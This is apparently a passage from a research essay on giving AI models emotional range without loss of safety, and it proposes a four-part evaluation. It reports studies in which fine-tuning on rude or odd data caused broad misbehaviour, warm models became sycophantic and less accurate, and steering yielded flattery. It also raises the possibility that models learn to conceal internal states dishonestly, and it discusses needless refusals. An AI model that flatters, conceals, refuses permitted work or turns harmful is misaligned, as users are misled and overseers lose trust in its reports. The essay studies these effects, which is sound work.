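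This is moderately reassuring about training on human fiction, but less so about methods that train on a model's own replies, such as emotional preference tuning, because those replies are also model-written answers in the assistant's turn. The eight questions do not test refusals either. In Samuel and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on Reddit stories fulfilled far more harmful requests than the aligned model, so human prose can weaken safety training without making a model broadly malicious.

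Who expresses an emotion may matter more than the emotion itself. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found much stronger and more consistent misalignment after training on answers with an "Evil" character trait than after training on incorrect advice. In such answers the assistant expresses malice as its own, unlike in a story about an evil character. Incorrect advice had almost no effect in that study, unlike in the GPT-4o experiments, so the size of these effects evidently depends on the set-up.

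*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the reverse arrangement, in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies. Models trained on these conversations produced less harmful output than models trained on ordinary empathetic ones. Training data can therefore contain hostility without making the assistant hostile, at least when the hostility comes from the user.

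The best evidence against a clean separation comes from training data that is odd or rude but harmless. In a forum experiment, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) produced wider misbehaviour by training a model on harmless answers about excrement. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, report the same for Llama 3.1 8B, with similar data and with 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes in art, music and colour. Another forum experiment, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, found that training on swearing also changed a model's wider behaviour. In all these cases the assistant itself voiced the odd or rude material, so they are evidence about voicing rather than depicting.

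*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on harmful data also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, such data would be a poor source of emotional range even if safety did not matter, because the model's villains might all sound alike. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that different kinds of harmful answer share a mechanism, and that removing the parts of a model responsible for it reduces emergent misalignment. This supports the idea that negative emotion can be separated from harmful behaviour, provided that writing an angry character does not depend on the same parts.

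None of these experiments trained a model to write sad or angry fiction and then checked how it treated users. Current evidence makes the third step of the opposing argument plausible for an assistant that expresses hostility itself, but doubtful for one that only depicts it.

### Warmth has costs too

Keeping the assistant uniformly gentle has side effects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the replies in a warmer style with the same content, and fine-tuned five models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They then tested the models on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

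The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tests range from 4.9 to 8.6. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, and most models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

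Fine-tuning alone does not explain the errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with "cold" replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. A less friendly assistant can therefore be at least as accurate, but the experiment did not test an angry or despairing style.

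The assistant itself spoke differently in both the warm and the cold models, and in the warm models this also changed what it told people. That counts against separating voicing an emotion from acting on it. It doesn't directly apply to writing a bitter eulogy, because nobody tested whether the warm models also wrote more consoling fiction.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they steered Claude. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" generally increased flattery, and steering away from them increased harshness. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. By default, Claude politely suggested coincidence. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings "a profound gift". When steered away from "calm", it swore and ordered the user to see a psychiatrist at once.

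### What developers ask for

Developers' published aims already distinguish the assistant's tone from what it may write for others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of the 2025 version, OpenAI describes the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says it can be adapted. In the same summary, OpenAI supports people's freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions", however challenging the topic, along with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse.

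These principles don't require a eulogy to be consoling. The default style governs how the assistant talks to the daughter, but she has creative freedom over the speech itself, so a model shouldn't soften the speech to match its own default style.

Anthropic also wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. But Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic warn against simply rewarding cheerfulness. They recommend a balanced emotional profile, like that of a trusted adviser who disagrees honestly but warmly. They also suggest that penalising displays of negative emotion could teach a model to conceal the underlying representations instead of removing them, and that the concealment could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They did not test this possibility.

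### Users in distress

The argument for a narrower emotional range with vulnerable users is that the assistant often cannot tell whether a request for a hopeless poem comes from a poet or from someone in danger, and a wrong guess could do much more harm to the person in danger than to the poet. If one such request in a thousand came from a person at immediate risk, and a consoling poem would protect that person, disappointing the other 999 users could easily be justified.

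The weak point is the assumption that consolation protects users, which none of the studies described here tested. A user who asked for no comfort may take comforting verses as proof that nobody is listening. The assistant can also offer help in its own voice without changing the poem. The findings on warmth raise another objection, since the warm models gave their least accurate answers to sad users.

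It is better for a model to fit its tone to the context than to use one tone for everyone. If a user has drafted three chapters of a bleak novel and asks for the fourth, the model should write a bleak chapter. If the same request follows a message about hoarded pills, the model should respond directly to the danger and leave the chapter for later. A uniformly gentle tone would give the novelist a false ending and do little to help the person in danger.

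But context can be missing or misleading, as when people describe their own despair as a character's, so the product matters as well as the conversation. A companion app for teenagers could reasonably have a narrower emotional range by default than a tool for novelists, and could check on the user sooner.

### A four-part test

To find out whether a remedy restores emotion safely, researchers could give the same prompts to the model before and after the remedy and record four results:

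1. **Emotional distance from human writing.** As with the letters to an estranged brother, readers label shuffled human and machine texts, and the score is the total variation distance between the two sets of labels.
2. **Instruction-following.** Researchers should supplement IFEval with emotional instructions, so that a eulogy with unwanted forgiveness counts as a failure.
3. **Harmful compliance.** This needs harmful requests, as in HarmBench, and also ordinary questions to which the model might volunteer harmful advice.
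4. **Needless refusal.** XSTest and OKTest supply harmless questions that sound dangerous. Requests for dark but legitimate writing, such as the hopeless narrator, belong here too.

The results should remain separate. In the following invented example, a single average could favour the wrong remedy.

| Result, in per cent | Before | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional distance from human writing | 40 | 15 | 18 |
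| Instructions followed | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Remedy A is best in three of the four rows, but it also made the model more compliant with all requests, including harmful ones. Remedy B recovers nearly as much emotion without increasing compliance.

A remedy that involves training also needs a control. For theirs, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of each model on harmless answers, nearly always to the same prompts. A test of the remedy would instead train the second copy on emotionally neutral answers. If both copies then refused less often, the cause would be fine-tuning in general rather than anger.

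Some of the prompts should resemble the training material. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that misbehaviour was strongest on prompts close to the training data in the original model's internal representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. After training an assistant on furious letters from tenants, for example, researchers could ask it for another such letter, then for its own opinion of landlords, and then for advice about a withheld deposit. Only the first answer should be angrier than before. If the assistant now advises breaking the landlord's windows, the anger has spread from the letters it writes to its own behaviour.

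Small samples could hide a real loss of safety. With 400 harmful requests and a compliance rate of 4%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so a rise to 6% could be due to chance. Sampling several answers per request would give a more precise compliance rate for each request, but covering more kinds of harm would require more requests.

Automatic judges also need checking. In the profanity experiment, models that were told to assess only the content of an answer still marked it down for swearing. A judge with this bias would report misconduct whenever a remedy restored anger. Before using a judge, researchers should confirm that it can distinguish furious but harmless answers from polite answers that contain dangerous advice.
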